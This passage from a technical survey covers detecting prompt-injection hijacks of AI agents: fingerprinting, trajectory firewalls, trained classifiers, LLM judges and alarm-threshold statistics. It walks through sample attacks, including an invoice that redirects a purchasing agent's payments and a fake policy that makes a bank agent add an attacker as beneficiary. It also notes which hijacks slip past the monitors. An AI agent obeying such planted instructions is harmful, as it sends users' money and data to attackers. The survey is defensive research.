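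Long-term averages would change too slowly to reveal a takeover. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a fingerprint that includes an agent's response time, refusal rate and average trade size over 30 days. If the agent made 300 trades averaging $5,000, a single $20,000 trade by a thief would raise the average by about $50. Comparing each session with earlier ones would be better, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that current agent frameworks do not keep the records this requires.

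A genuine user's behavior can also look like a takeover. *Agent Authenticator* points out that services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for, so the record of normal behavior may already contain both. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes a feature that lets a person step into an automated browser session to log in or enter sensitive data, then hand control back. A detector that treated human typing as a sign of theft would raise an alarm every time someone used this feature.

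## Checking whether injected instructions have hijacked the agent

When an agent obeys a planted instruction, its model, keys and harness stay the same, so an operator has to look for the hijack in what the agent does. The operator can compare the agent's actions with a baseline of its normal behavior, which is fingerprinting in the strict sense, or train a classifier on examples of hijacked agents. A third method, checking whether the user's task explains each action, requires no examples of past behavior.

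Each approach has caught most hijacks in at least one published test, but the attacks in those tests are mostly synthetic or simulated. All three approaches are less reliable when the task itself allows outside content to determine who gets paid.

### How a hijack unfolds

Suppose the company asks its purchasing agent to pay the week's invoices, and an attacker has added an instruction to one of them:

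| Step | Tool call | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List new invoices | Three invoices | Benign |
| 2 | Look up the order for the first invoice | The amounts match | Benign |
| 3 | Open the second invoice | The invoice, with an instruction to send all future payments to a new account | Injection point |
| 4 | Change the supplier's account details | Saved | Hijacked |
| 5 | Pay the second invoice | Paid into the new account | Hijacked |

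*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) labels all 71,024 steps of 12,536 synthetic trajectories, distinguishing the injection point from the hijacked steps. The injection point is the step whose result contains the injected instruction. The agent's action at that step is still legitimate, such as opening an invoice it had good reason to open. Hijacked steps are those where the agent's action serves the attacker.

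Not every hijack continues to the end of the session, and some injections fail:

| Variant | Order of steps | What the purchasing agent might do | Trajectories in AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | Benign, injection, then only hijacked steps | Change the account and pay into it | 3,136 |
| Partial hijack | Benign, injection, one or two hijacked steps, then benign | Change the account, notice that the supplier never confirmed it, and return to the task | 1,500 |
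| Delayed execution | Benign, injection, more benign steps, one hijacked step, then benign | Pay two other invoices correctly, send one payment to the attacker, and finish the list | 900 |
| Resisted injection | Benign, failed injection, then benign | Refuse the instruction and pay into the account on file | 1,500 |

The partial and delayed variants are harder to detect because only one or two steps differ from a normal session. One changed step is enough to lose money if the agent pays invoices.

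The resisted injections test whether a detector can distinguish a failed attack from a successful one. An operator may want to know about both, but only a successful attack calls for reversing payments. The rest of AgentDrift consists of 4,000 ordinary trajectories and 1,500 that Pinjari and Saint-Germain call hard negatives, in which legitimate content looks like an attack.

One open model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote everything in these trajectories, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. No real agent or tools ran. This made every step easy to label, but it also gave detectors clues that real sessions would not contain.

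### The same call can be routine or theft

In one AgentDrift trajectory, a bank's agent handles a request for a $10,000 loan. It checks the credit score and account balance, then looks up the fees. The result lists the fees but also includes a fake policy that all applicants' sensitive information must be sent to an outside address for review. The agent treats the policy as real and adds the address to the customer's list of beneficiaries. Adding a beneficiary is an ordinary banking operation, but this one is suspicious because the address belongs to a domain that only resembles the bank's.

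In a hard negative, an email agent summarizes a discussion for two colleagues. One message asks for a document to go to an audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 transfer to a vendor. The wording resembles an attack, but the audit address and both recipients belong to the user's company.

To separate such cases, AgentDrift supplies a list of the user's contacts with each trajectory. Let E be the set of known email addresses and D the set of their domains. A step has an outside recipient if its arguments contain an address m for which

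m ∉ E and domain(m) ∉ D.

This test would be too crude for the purchasing agent, because all of its suppliers are outside the company. The test would need a list of approved suppliers and their bank accounts. The list would also have to be one the agent can't edit, since a hijacked agent could otherwise change the account on file before paying into it, as in the first table.

In each of two sessions, an agent might open an invoice, find the matching purchase order and pay. The money could go to the account on file in one session and to an account from a fraudulent email in the other. A detector that receives only the tool names and their sequence must give both sessions the same score, whatever its algorithm. The Unix command histories had the same limitation because they recorded commands without file names.

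### Comparing a session with normal behavior

The order of tool calls is still useful against cruder attacks. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents a firewall called Praetor that checks the order and arguments of the calls, and blocks a call before the tool executes it.

Praetor enrolls an agent from trajectories known to be genuine. It describes the agent's position in a task by the current tool and the three tools before it. Praetor permits every move between positions that occurs in the enrollment data, but discards positions with fewer than three recorded onward moves. The remaining positions and the moves between them form a finite automaton. In Dang's customer-service agent, each position permits an average of 1.8 of the 15 tools.

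For each permitted move, Praetor also learns limits on the arguments:

| Argument | What Praetor accepts | Purchasing example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The observed range, widened by 5% at each end | Payments of $190 to $8,400, if earlier ones ranged from $200 to $8,000 |
| Free text | Text about as close in meaning to the average example as the enrollment texts were | A reason for payment similar to earlier reasons |
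| Category or sensitive value | Exact matches with observed values only | An account that the agent has paid before |

A sentence encoder is a neural network that measures closeness in meaning by turning text into lists of numbers. Account numbers should go in the last row, because the encoder may score two different ones as nearly alike. The drawback is that Praetor would block the first payment to every new supplier until someone approved it.

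Suppose an injected instruction tells the purchasing agent to pay as soon as it opens the invoice. If the agent has always looked up the order before paying, Praetor blocks the payment because it comes too early in the sequence of calls. If the instruction changes only the account and leaves the sequence intact, Praetor has to rely on its limits on arguments to catch the change.

Dang tested Praetor with simulated attacks from a benchmark called Agent Security Bench, making 1,000 attempts for each type of attack against each agent. For indirect prompt injection, the shares of attacks that succeeded were:

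| Agents | No firewall | Aegis | Praetor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, operating-system automation and database administration (average) | 78.1% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Travel planner | Not given | Not given | 12.4% |
| Research agent | Not given | Not given | 18.2% |

Aegis, an existing firewall, evaluates each call regardless of the order of the calls before it. Praetor did much better on the agents with fixed routines than on the travel planner and research agent, whose work varies more, so their automata have to permit more. A purchasing agent that follows the same procedure for every invoice is closer to the agents with fixed routines.

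To test whether tracking earlier calls helps, Dang built 200 attacks that begin with three normal steps and end with a malicious one. All of them succeeded when Praetor tracked only one earlier tool, 45% when it tracked two, and none when it tracked three. Tracking four or five left too little enrollment data for each sequence of tools. The share of genuine tasks that failed because of a wrongful block rose from 2.0% with three tools to 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five.

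A plain list of permitted tools would have stopped some of the attacks that Praetor blocked. When attackers tried to extract data from the customer-service agent in several steps, 42% of the blocks occurred because the final tool never appeared in the enrollment data. For operating-system automation, the share was only 15%, so the order of calls contributed more. The genuine trajectories also came from one benchmark and the attacks from another, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Dang set aside only 100 genuine trajectories for testing, too few to measure a 2% failure rate precisely.

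A separate experiment supports checking arguments as well as order. Dang attached malicious endings to normal openings to make 1,000 attack sequences, 14 of which followed a permitted order. The limits on arguments stopped all 14, but with so few cases, the true share of such attacks that get past the limits could be as high as 23%. Dang concludes that the defense ultimately has to rely on exact matching of sensitive values, which fits the earlier point about recipients.

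### A baseline for a purchasing agent

Praetor treats a new order of calls as suspicious even if the order doesn't matter. For example, a purchasing agent could reasonably consider supplier A's offer before or after supplier B's. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) allows for this and tests two agents, one of which handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer.

TraceAegis first sorts the agent's tools into levels by the order in which the agent normally calls them. Tools on the same level are interchangeable. TraceAegis then splits each trajectory into short units that follow the levels downward. In the other test, an agent directs patients to clinic departments. If it looks up a patient's symptoms, analyzes them and then consults two departments, TraceAegis makes one unit for each department, both starting with the symptom lookup.

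Next, a language model summarizes similar units as rules with conditions. If patients with knee pain and patients with arm pain both went to orthopedics, the rule covers both complaints. To check a new trajectory, TraceAegis first looks for units with an unfamiliar structure. If it finds none, it checks whether the conditions hold. A trajectory that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check, even though the order of the calls is familiar.

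For each agent, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal trajectories and 300 abnormal ones. The detector's performance depended on the language model that it used. These are the results for the purchasing agent with the best and worst of five models:

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Model alone | 95.5% | 49.0% | 0.648 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | TraceAegis | 94.0% | 93.3% | 0.936 |
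| Gemma-3-27B | Model alone | 98.1% | 34.7% | 0.512 |
| Gemma-3-27B | TraceAegis | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.739 |

The baseline clearly helps the model find abnormal sessions, but it also causes some false alarms. The test contained about as many normal trajectories as abnormal ones, so the best result implies that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 6% of the normal ones. With Gemma, that figure was more than 20%.

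Liu and colleagues use "abnormal" to cover both hijacking and honest mistakes, such as a tool that sends a patient with a cough to psychiatry. They made half of the abnormal trajectories by slightly altering normal tasks or tool results. An operator who received an alarm would still have to find out whether there was an attacker.

TraceAegis was also tested on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities while the company's own security testers attacked the agent. In one attack, a planted configuration file led the agent to write its report before verifying the findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences (94.3%). This is better evidence than the synthetic data because the agent was in production, but the test covered only attacks, so it doesn't measure how often normal sessions would raise an alarm.

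*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead derives its baseline from the agents' configuration. The system represents agents and tools as points in a graph, with their messages and calls as the lines between them. A language model reads the configuration and predicts normal and dangerous paths through the graph, and security experts correct the predictions. The baseline describes how the agents should behave and does not come from recorded behavior, so it is not strictly a fingerprint, but it is available before the agents have done any work.

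In one example from He and colleagues, a malicious message causes an email assistant to send a reply containing false information. The message passes from the inbox to a classifier, then to the component that writes replies, and finally to the outgoing mail tool. He and colleagues list this path among the assistant's normal ones, so the path alone is not enough to detect the attack. SentinelAgent also has to check the reply's recipient and content, using other models to look for injections and departures from the agents' goals. It detected both attacks on the assistant, but He and colleagues report case studies without error rates, so an operator cannot tell how it compares with Praetor or TraceAegis.

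### Training a detector on labeled hijacks

A baseline detector has to learn about each agent separately. A classifier trained on hijacks could in principle learn what hijacks have in common and then work on agents that were not in its training data. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained such a classifier on their AgentDrift data in *DriftNet*.

For each step, DriftNet combines the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result into one passage, which a sentence encoder turns into 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe whether the arguments contain email addresses or web links, and whether these are outside the user's known contacts. These four describe only what the agent did, so they are all zero when the bank's agent reads the fake policy. The ones for outside email addresses rise when it adds the attacker's address as a beneficiary.

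A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then processes all the steps together. It outputs the probability that the agent was hijacked and a label for every step. In the purchasing example, with correct labels, the company would know to distrust the second invoice, restore the supplier's account details and try to recover the payment.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained DriftNet on 9,081 trajectories and tested it on 1,722 others built from different task descriptions. It detected 763 of the 775 hijacked trajectories and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 947, for an F1 of 0.983. It identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of the hijacked trajectories.

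They compared it with a simple surface baseline, a logistic regression on six features, such as the number of steps, the number of outside recipients and the number of matches with 26 suspicious keywords. These are the shares that each detector flagged:

| Type of trajectory | Number tested | Surface baseline | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
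| Delayed execution | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Resisted injection | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Hard negative | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |

The baseline works when a long run of steps serves the attacker but fails when only one or two do. Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that DriftNet does better on partial and delayed hijacks because it uses the sequence of steps rather than surface features.

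Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) give good reason to doubt this in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They trained a tf-idf classifier on AgentDrift, using only single words and pairs of neighboring words. These features do not record the order of the steps, yet the classifier's AUROC was 0.999. The strongest sign that a trajectory was not a hijack was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the ordinary training trajectories and fewer than 5% of the hijacked ones. Removing all digits made almost no difference, because many other words also indicated the category.

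Surface features can therefore be informative, and the six-feature baseline did badly because it used the wrong ones. DriftNet's 98.6% on partial hijacks, against the baseline's 11.1%, is a real difference on this data, but it isn't good evidence that DriftNet has learned to recognize how a hijack unfolds. The people and companies in a trajectory also help reveal its category. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that choosing the category that most often went with a trajectory's set of people and companies gave the right answer 86.9% of the time.

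The perfect result on resisted injections may also be partly due to how the data were generated. The generator had to explain every refusal, and its explanations average 54 words, but a real agent may ignore a planted instruction without comment. However, Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet without the agent's reasoning and still obtained an F1 of 0.973, so the reasoning can't account for most of its overall performance.

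DriftNet's mistakes suggest which attacks would be hard to detect. Of the 12 hijacks it missed, eight were delayed and three partial. In 11, the hijacked steps involved only internal operations, such as freezing a card or moving an email, so there was no outside recipient to notice. In nine, the supposed injection contained no readable instruction, which suggests errors in the data rather than in the detector. Lowering the alarm threshold would have caught few of them, because DriftNet gave 11 of the 12 a hijack probability below 12%.

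So far, DriftNet is a tool for investigating completed sessions. Its transformer uses later steps to interpret earlier ones, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain have not tested it on sessions still in progress. The purchasing company might learn exactly which payment to reverse, but only after the agent had made it. Such training may also not apply widely, since the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on another benchmark.

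### Asking a judge whether the task explains an action

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall security software, gives a language model the user's request and a record of what the agent has done so far. The model then judges whether the agent's newest action serves some goal other than the user's. AlignmentCheck repeats this at every step and flags the session if any step is suspicious. It requires no training on hijacks and no enrollment.

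Suppose the purchasing agent's task is to compare three offers and recommend one. If the agent makes a payment, the judge should flag it, even if the agent has made similar payments on other days. A baseline that covered all the agent's jobs might treat the payment as normal.

Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck's published instructions with two models as the judge. In their version, the judge sees the names and arguments of the tool calls but not the results. The judge therefore sees an attacker's instruction only if the agent copies it into an argument. They ran the tests on AgentDrift and on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which real models carry out office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers try to redirect them. The AgentDojo data included 2,294 hijacked sessions, 392 normal ones and 4,987 in which the attack failed.

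| Judge | Data | Hijacked sessions flagged | Normal sessions flagged | Failed attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | Not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 6.3% |

(The normal sessions from AgentDrift include hard negatives, which make up 27% of them.)

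The judge caught most hijacks in both datasets, though Meta had evaluated the judge's instructions on AgentDojo, so the results there may somewhat overstate its performance. The false alarm rate varied much more between models and datasets. Claude rarely flagged normal AgentDojo sessions but flagged almost a third of normal AgentDrift sessions. Similarly, when Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a language model to screen the AgentDrift data, it misclassified the hard negatives.

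Flagging a session because of one step also makes long sessions more likely to cause false alarms. If the judge wrongly objects to a fraction p of normal steps and its errors are independent, it will flag a normal session of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p = 0.03 and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 24% over nine steps, the average length of a normal trajectory for the TraceAegis purchasing agent, and 60% over 30 steps. Real errors are probably not independent, because a judge that misinterprets the task may wrongly flag several steps for the same reason. Even so, a judge that seems accurate on single actions can still raise disruptive false alarms on a long job.

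### Running the agent again without its task

MELON tests whether an agent's tool calls depend on the user's task, as they should if the agent is serving the user. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, it runs the agent again on the same tool results with the user's task masked, then compares the tool calls from the two runs. If the agent makes the same call in both runs, the tool results must have prompted it, and MELON flags a hijack.

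In the first example, the second invoice contains an instruction to change the supplier's account details. An agent that obeys it while processing the company's invoices may well also obey it when that task is masked, so the same call would appear in both runs. An agent that resists would not make the call in either run. MELON therefore checks for injections that succeed, which fits its developers' aim of not interrupting agents that ignore an attack.

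MELON reruns the agent, so it needs extra model calls and an operator who controls the live agent. It can't work from a recorded trajectory alone, so Abbasi and colleagues left it out of their audit of detectors that score recorded sessions. But MELON can act before the harness executes a suspicious tool call.

MELON and AlignmentCheck both have difficulty detecting fraud that changes a fact instead of giving an order. For example, an invoice might list the wrong bank account. With the task masked, the agent has no reason to pay, so the payment appears only in the original run and MELON raises no alarm. AlignmentCheck's judge might also approve the payment, because the user asked the agent to pay invoices and nothing in the request or the action shows that the account is wrong. AgentDrift includes attacks of this kind, in which the agent uses the correct tool with corrupted arguments.

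MELON could also make the opposite error and mistake a colleague's harmless request for an attack, if the agent would carry out that request even with its task masked. Users often want an agent to follow instructions from other people, for example when they ask it to deal with whatever is in the inbox. AgentDyn, which presents another benchmark, notes that most third-party instructions are benign and helpful, according to Pinjari and Saint-Germain.

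A more specific task would help the judge. If the company told its agent to pay only into accounts on file, a judge that could see those accounts could recognize a payment to a different one. But an ordinary program could make the same comparison more reliably, so the purchasing company should check payment accounts with a fixed rule and use a judge for actions that are harder to specify in advance.

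### How an identity test might react to a hijack

A perfect test of model identity would give the same result with or without any of these attacks. The error rates for LIDAR, LINEUP and the browser fingerprint come from sessions without planted instructions, so they don't show how often a hijack would cause a false alarm about the model's identity.

The closest evidence comes from the browser study, whose classifier became much less accurate when Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the agent's instructions on how to browse. An injection also gives the agent new instructions, so it may reduce accuracy too. LINEUP should be less affected because its references share the same history, including the injection.

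A direct experiment would run the enrolled models on the same tasks with and without injections and count how often the identity test rejected the genuine model. It should report these counts separately for injections the agent followed and those it resisted. If rejections rose only when the agent followed the injection, the change in its actions would be the likely cause. If they also rose when it resisted, the injected text itself might be altering the fingerprint.

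Much of the data for such a test already exists. The AgentDojo recordings that Abbasi and colleagues used show the same five models in normal sessions, successful hijacks and failed attacks. However, one version of GPT-4o accounts for 81% of the successful hijacks.

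## Setting an alarm threshold when attacks are rare

When hijacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it performs well in tests. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, it would raise 12 false alarms for every true one. Checking a session many times makes the problem worse. An operator can choose a threshold based on how many alarms its staff can review and how much harm a missed hijack would do. It should first measure false alarms on its own agent, because published error rates often don't hold for other agents.

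### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose attackers hijack a share π of sessions. The detector catches a share TPR of those (its recall) and wrongly flags a share FPR of all the others (its false-positive rate). The share of alarms that are true is then

precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR].

This is Bayes' theorem, which *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied to computer security. The paper starts with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the test finds the one sick person but also flags about 100 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

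The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 is close to a behavioral fingerprint. It counts how often the agent calls each tool and adds ten other measurements, such as the number of steps and the average length of the tools' results. On AgentDrift it had a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. In 1,000 sessions with 20 hijacks, it would raise 0.771 × 20 ≈ 15 true alarms and 0.192 × 980 ≈ 188 false ones, a precision of 0.076. The same error rates give very different results at other attack rates:

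| Hijacks per 1,000 sessions | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 386 | 96 | 80% |
| 100 | 77 | 173 | 31% |
| 20 | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 192 | 0.4% |

If 20 in 1,000 sessions are hijacked, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1.6%, with no loss of recall, for half the alarms to be true. If only 1 in 1,000 is hijacked, it would have to fall below 0.1%. The real hijack rate is unknown. Abbasi and colleagues considered rates from 1% to 10%, but they stopped at 1% because of the size of their test set, so real rates may well be lower.

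Substitution may be much more common than hijacking, at least among unofficial resellers. In Tian's main test, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutes and flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. At those rates, about 83% of its alarms would be true if a reseller substituted the model in a quarter of its sessions, but only about 23% would be true if the reseller did so in 2% of sessions.

Axelsson's best-known figure, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, is much stricter than any of these. It comes from an example in which a small computer network produces a million log records a day and two intrusions affect ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need that rate for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. The rate is per record, so a detector that judges whole sessions can tolerate a higher one because it makes far fewer decisions. Axelsson also acknowledges that someone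 using a stolen identity would probably leave more than ten records of evidence.

The warning about the people who answer the alarms is easier to apply to agents. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. Advice for burglars, which Axelsson traces to 1948, is to break in while a building is in normal use, because the guards are then used to false alarms.

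### What balanced tests leave out

Most published tests contain a far higher share of attacks than an operator is likely to see. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agents, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, SentinelAgent and DriftNet. In the test sets that contained both normal and abnormal cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. Only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold, such as AUROC. Six didn't test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only Praetor's included attackers who adapted to the detector. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed some work.

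DriftNet's alarms would be less reliable if attacks were rarer. In its own test, 98% of its alarms were true, but with the same error rates and a 2% attack rate, about 58% would be. DriftNet would still be useful at that level if it performed as well on real sessions as on AgentDrift's synthetic ones.

Precision also depends on how many of the normal sessions are hard negatives, which resemble attacks. For the purchasing agent, one might be a session in which a real supplier announces a new bank account and the company has approved the change. The detector from the first example flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. Its precision at a 2% attack rate therefore varies threefold:

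| Sessions without a hijack | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the test set | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.039 |

A company whose suppliers often change their details should expect more false alarms than one with a stable supplier list. The company can't estimate how many from a published precision figure unless the researchers describe the normal sessions used to calculate it.

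### New tools and new benchmarks

Detectors that rely on tool names do badly when an agent starts using tools that were absent from training. Abbasi and colleagues measured this by hiding a growing share of the tool names in the AgentDrift test sessions while leaving the sessions otherwise unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False positives, all known | False positives, none known |
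|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten measurements, no tool names | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| The same, plus tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Ten measurements, plus the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| The same, trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The best of the first three detectors became the worst. Their ranking changed when about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools, so a company could lose the advantage of a more elaborate detector without replacing all its tools.

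The cause was mostly technical. The sequence detector gives every unfamiliar tool the same code, and because that code never occurred in training, the detector never learned how to interpret it. In practice, the code made normal sessions look more like attacks. Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training largely solved the problem without reducing accuracy on familiar tools. But this isn't a complete remedy, because a detector modeled on DriftNet, which reads text and has no such code, also had threshold trouble when Abbasi and colleagues tested it on a type of work missing from its training data. In three of five such tests, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%, and in the other two, its recall fell to 35% and 62%.

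The detectors did even worse when moved to another benchmark. After training on AgentDrift, they had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, about the same as guessing. The one from the first example flagged 22.4% of the normal sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The same types of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo can be learned. But the top score came from a tf-idf classifier that probably recognized stock phrases. Five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the normal ones. They also appeared in 94.7% of the failed attacks, so they are evidence of an attempted hijack, whether or not it succeeded. Cues that an attacker can control, such as the wording or length of a tool's result, are generally unreliable.

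The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a hijack, among other things, so Abbasi and colleagues can't say which difference caused the failure.

AlignmentCheck, which needs no training, did transfer. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93 with either of the two models that Abbasi and colleagues used as the judge. Its precision at a 2% attack rate was still low:

| Judge | Precision on AgentDojo | Precision on AgentDrift |
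|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.320 | 0.054 |

The 0.320 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.591, because it depends on about 15 false alarms in 392 normal sessions. Some of those occurred because Claude refused to answer, which the software counts as an alarm. Even so, the judge that did better on one benchmark did worse on the other, so an operator would need to test both on its own sessions before choosing one.

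### Many checks, one false alarm

As with AlignmentCheck, false alarms add up when a detector checks every action. At a false-positive rate of 1% per check, 50 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of genuine sessions (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). If the checks aren't independent, the rate per check doesn't determine the rate per session. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that the session rate can then be anywhere from the rate for one check to the sum of the rates for all of them, or 1% to 50% in this example.

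Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured the effect for fifteen detectors of a simpler kind. They are classifiers that screen each tool result for planted instructions before the agent reads it. To get results that were certain to be harmless, Liu took tasks from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, and executed the correct tool calls with no attack and no language model. A task counted as blocked if the detector flagged any of its results. These are six of the fifteen:

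| Detector | Harmless results flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Harmless results flagged, τ-bench | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
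| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% |

(The false alarms are at each detector's normal threshold. The injections caught are at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms.)

Detectors' false-positive rates on ordinary writing did not predict their rates on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results. Although AgentDojo tasks averaged only 3.5 tool results each, a false-positive rate of about 30% was enough to block well over half of the tasks. PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence.

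Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other, but their ability to catch injections was much less consistent. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on a third benchmark, BIPIA, whose material was part of PIGuard's training data, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. False alarm rates are therefore more likely than detection rates to stay the same from one agent to another. They are also easier for the purchasing company to measure, since it needs only its own harmless tool results.

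### A threshold for the whole session

The purchasing company could divide its tolerance for false alarms among the checks. To keep the false alarm rate for a session of 50 checks at or below 1%, it would allow 0.02% per check. This works even if false alarms on different checks are correlated, but it can make the detector miss more attacks than necessary, and the company has to know the number of checks in advance.

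*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) presents a better method, developed to stop agents heading for a wrong answer but usable with any score. The operator collects genuine sessions, records the highest score each one reaches, and sets the threshold near the top of those maxima. A genuine session raises a false alarm only if its maximum exceeds the threshold, so the method accounts for any number of checks, however they are related.

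How many sessions does this take? Suppose the company sets the threshold at the highest maximum among n genuine sessions and wants a false-positive rate of at most α. It fails only if all n maxima happen to fall below the level that a share α of genuine sessions would exceed, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep that probability below δ, the company needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With δ = 0.05, the company needs at least 59 sessions for a 5% false-positive rate and 299 for 1%. A threshold set at the highest score seen in those sessions may miss most hijacks. With more sessions, the company could choose a lower threshold with the same assurance.

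The calculation also assumes that future sessions resemble the enrolled ones. Gao set thresholds on 100 groups of AgentDojo runs to allow 10% false alarms, but the false alarm rate on new tasks was 18.7% to 20.0%. Chance alone would rarely cause so large a gap. Some of Gao's monitors read the model's internal activations, which the purchasing company can't see, but one that used only the visible history also had a 20.0% false alarm rate. Another monitor in the study had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at its 5% threshold, caught none of the 38 groups that included a successful attack.

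### Adding up weak evidence

A single odd action proves little, but several in a row may be good evidence that something has changed. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, is the standard way to combine them. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it as follows. Each action x gets a score

ℓ(x) = ln [ P(x | compromised) / P(x | normal) ],

which is positive if the action is more typical of a compromised agent. The detector keeps a running total that can't fall below zero,

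Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

Suppose that 10% of the purchasing agent's actions are unusual in normal work, and that 40% would be if an intruder took over. An unusual action then scores ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 and a usual one ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41. In this invented run, the intruder takes over after the sixth action and b is 3:

| Action | Acting | Type | Score | W |
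|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Usual | −0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | Agent | Unusual | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 | Agent | Usual | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| 4 | Agent | Usual | −0.41 | 0.58 |
| 5 | Agent | Usual | −0.41 | 0.17 |
| 6 | Agent | Usual | −0.41 | 0 |
| 7 | Intruder | Unusual | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 8 | Intruder | Usual | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| 9 | Intruder | Unusual | +1.39 | 2.37 |
| 10 | Intruder | Unusual | +1.39 | 3.75, alarm |

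The genuine agent's odd second action is soon forgotten, and the intruder completes four actions before the alarm. But a threshold of 3 would also raise a false alarm about once every 200 normal actions, which is too often for a busy agent. If the company wants at least A normal actions between false alarms on average, it can set b = ln A. The average delay is then roughly

ln A / D,

where D is the average score of an action after the change. Here D is 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41 ≈ 0.31. With A = 1,000, b is 6.9 and the intruder would complete about 22 actions before detection.

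Keeping W from falling below zero is important for catching a change partway through a session. Without that limit, 100 normal actions would bring the total down to about −23, and an intruder who then took over could complete about 80 actions before the total reached 3. The advantage of having no limit is that, if the probabilities are right, the chance of a genuine session's total ever reaching ln(1/α) is at most α, however long the session. With the limit, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if a session is long enough.

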